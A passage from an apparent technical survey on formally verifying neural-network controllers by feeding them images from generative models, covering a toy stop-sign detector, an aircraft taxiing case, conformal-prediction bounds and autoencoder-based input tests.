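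They also improved the verification. They settled all 10,000 cells of Cai and colleagues' greyscale problem with the original GAN, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes that start in the other 3,464. More than half of the proofs worked backwards from the crash states to show that the car couldn't reach them in the remaining time. The analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours. They have settled over 80% of the cells with their own generator for colour images, though with a simpler perception network than the original.

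We can learn little about real driving from a complete answer to the greyscale problem, because its GAN scored only 0.449 for similarity, the lowest of the generators compared, and the proof covers only the narrow latent range described above.

### A detector on the generated image

The generated image can go to more than one network. If G feeds both a controller f and a detector g, the merged graph contains three networks, and the stop-sign property becomes

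for all s and z: g(G(s, z)) ≥ 0.5 → f(G(s, z)) ≥ 0.9

In the toy example, g = 2·s − 0.2·z − 1 wherever the detector's ReLU is on. The lowest f at which the detector fires is 1.15, at s = 0.85 and z = 1. The property therefore holds even at a braking threshold of 1.1, although it failed at that threshold when checked over the whole square. The earlier counterexample, (1, 0.5), no longer applies because this generator never produces an image with more red than octagon.

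With the state, we can also check the detector, which the stop-sign property alone did not allow. The claim "if s ≥ 0.8, the detector fires" is false, because a fairly close but faded sign (s = 0.8, z = 1) gives g = 0.4, although the controller brakes. The claim is true if the threshold is raised to s ≥ 0.85. For the generated images, the state provides the definition of "a stop sign is close" that was missing for photographs.

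The annual competition's cGAN benchmark comes close to this arrangement, since it joins a generator to a network that estimates a distance. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the second network is a discriminator that also scores how real the image looks, but the queries constrain only the distance. A controller that reads the same image would be the third network.

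### Images that the generator cannot draw

All these theorems are about generated images. With four inputs, the aircraft's generator can cover at most a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of images, so a real picture will almost never lie exactly on it. The toy generator likewise can't produce the faded sign from the first section, (0.2, 1), for which the car doesn't brake, because x1 is at least 0.8 in any image it generates with x2 equal to 1.

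To measure the gap between real and generated images, Katz and colleagues search for the closest image the generator can produce to each training image. This means minimising a distance over the generator's inputs, which a verifier can do. Their recall metric is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of a generated one. The generator that copied the larger generator did clearly better than the one with mode collapse. The better generator's worst match showed the edge line at a slightly wrong angle, while the other's worst match lacked large parts of a dash. In simulations from nine starting positions, the aircraft also followed similar paths with real and generated images.

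The metric is useful for choosing between generators, but it can't extend the theorem to real images. Adversarial examples show that a network can react very differently to two images that are almost the same. Covering the real images would take a stronger property, in which e is any change of size at most r:

for all s, z and e: Q(s, C(G(s, z) + e))

If every real image lies within r of one that the generator produces for the same state, this property covers all real images. But e adds 128 inputs, which undoes the reduction that the generator achieved. Engineers can also check the condition only on a sample of real images. Katz and colleagues leave combining the generator with noise to future work, along with other weather and times of day.

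Geng and colleagues run the system from random starting states, once with the simulator's images and once with generated ones, and record the largest difference between each pair of paths. They then use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn these differences into a bound that holds for a new run with, for example, 95% probability. Enlarging the reachable set by this bound gives a guarantee about the system with the simulator's images.

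The enlargement had little effect on a car climbing a hill, where the share of successful cells that the verifier could prove fell from 96% to 94%. On the pendulum it fell from 93% to 65%, and on CartPole from 85% to 13%, because small errors grow quickly there. The guarantee also changes from covering every start to covering 95% of random starts, and it applies only to starts and images like those in the sample. A later version of the paper leaves extending it beyond them to future work. Akinwande and colleagues compare their generator only with unseen simulator images, and say that no formal guarantee connects it to a camera.

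### Generating inputs or testing them

Xie and colleagues restrict the inputs with an autoencoder that tests images, while the verifier searches over all pixels. With a generator, the verifier instead searches over a few numbers and can only return images that the generator can produce, each with the state it came from. These images can still be unrealistic, as the artefacts on the runway showed.

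Both methods can leave out real images, but this is easier to notice with a test than with a generator. A car can run the autoencoder on each camera image and raise an alarm when the image falls outside the proof. A generator offers no such check, because determining whether it could produce a given image requires a search over s and z. Real images also almost never match a generated one exactly, so the alarm would need a tolerance, which the proof would have to cover too.

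A query can use both methods by testing the generated image. In the cGAN benchmark, for example, the "if" part could require a minimum realism score, which might exclude artefacts without narrowing the latent range by hand. However, the generator was trained to produce images that its discriminator scores as real, so a test from a separately trained network would be more convincing.
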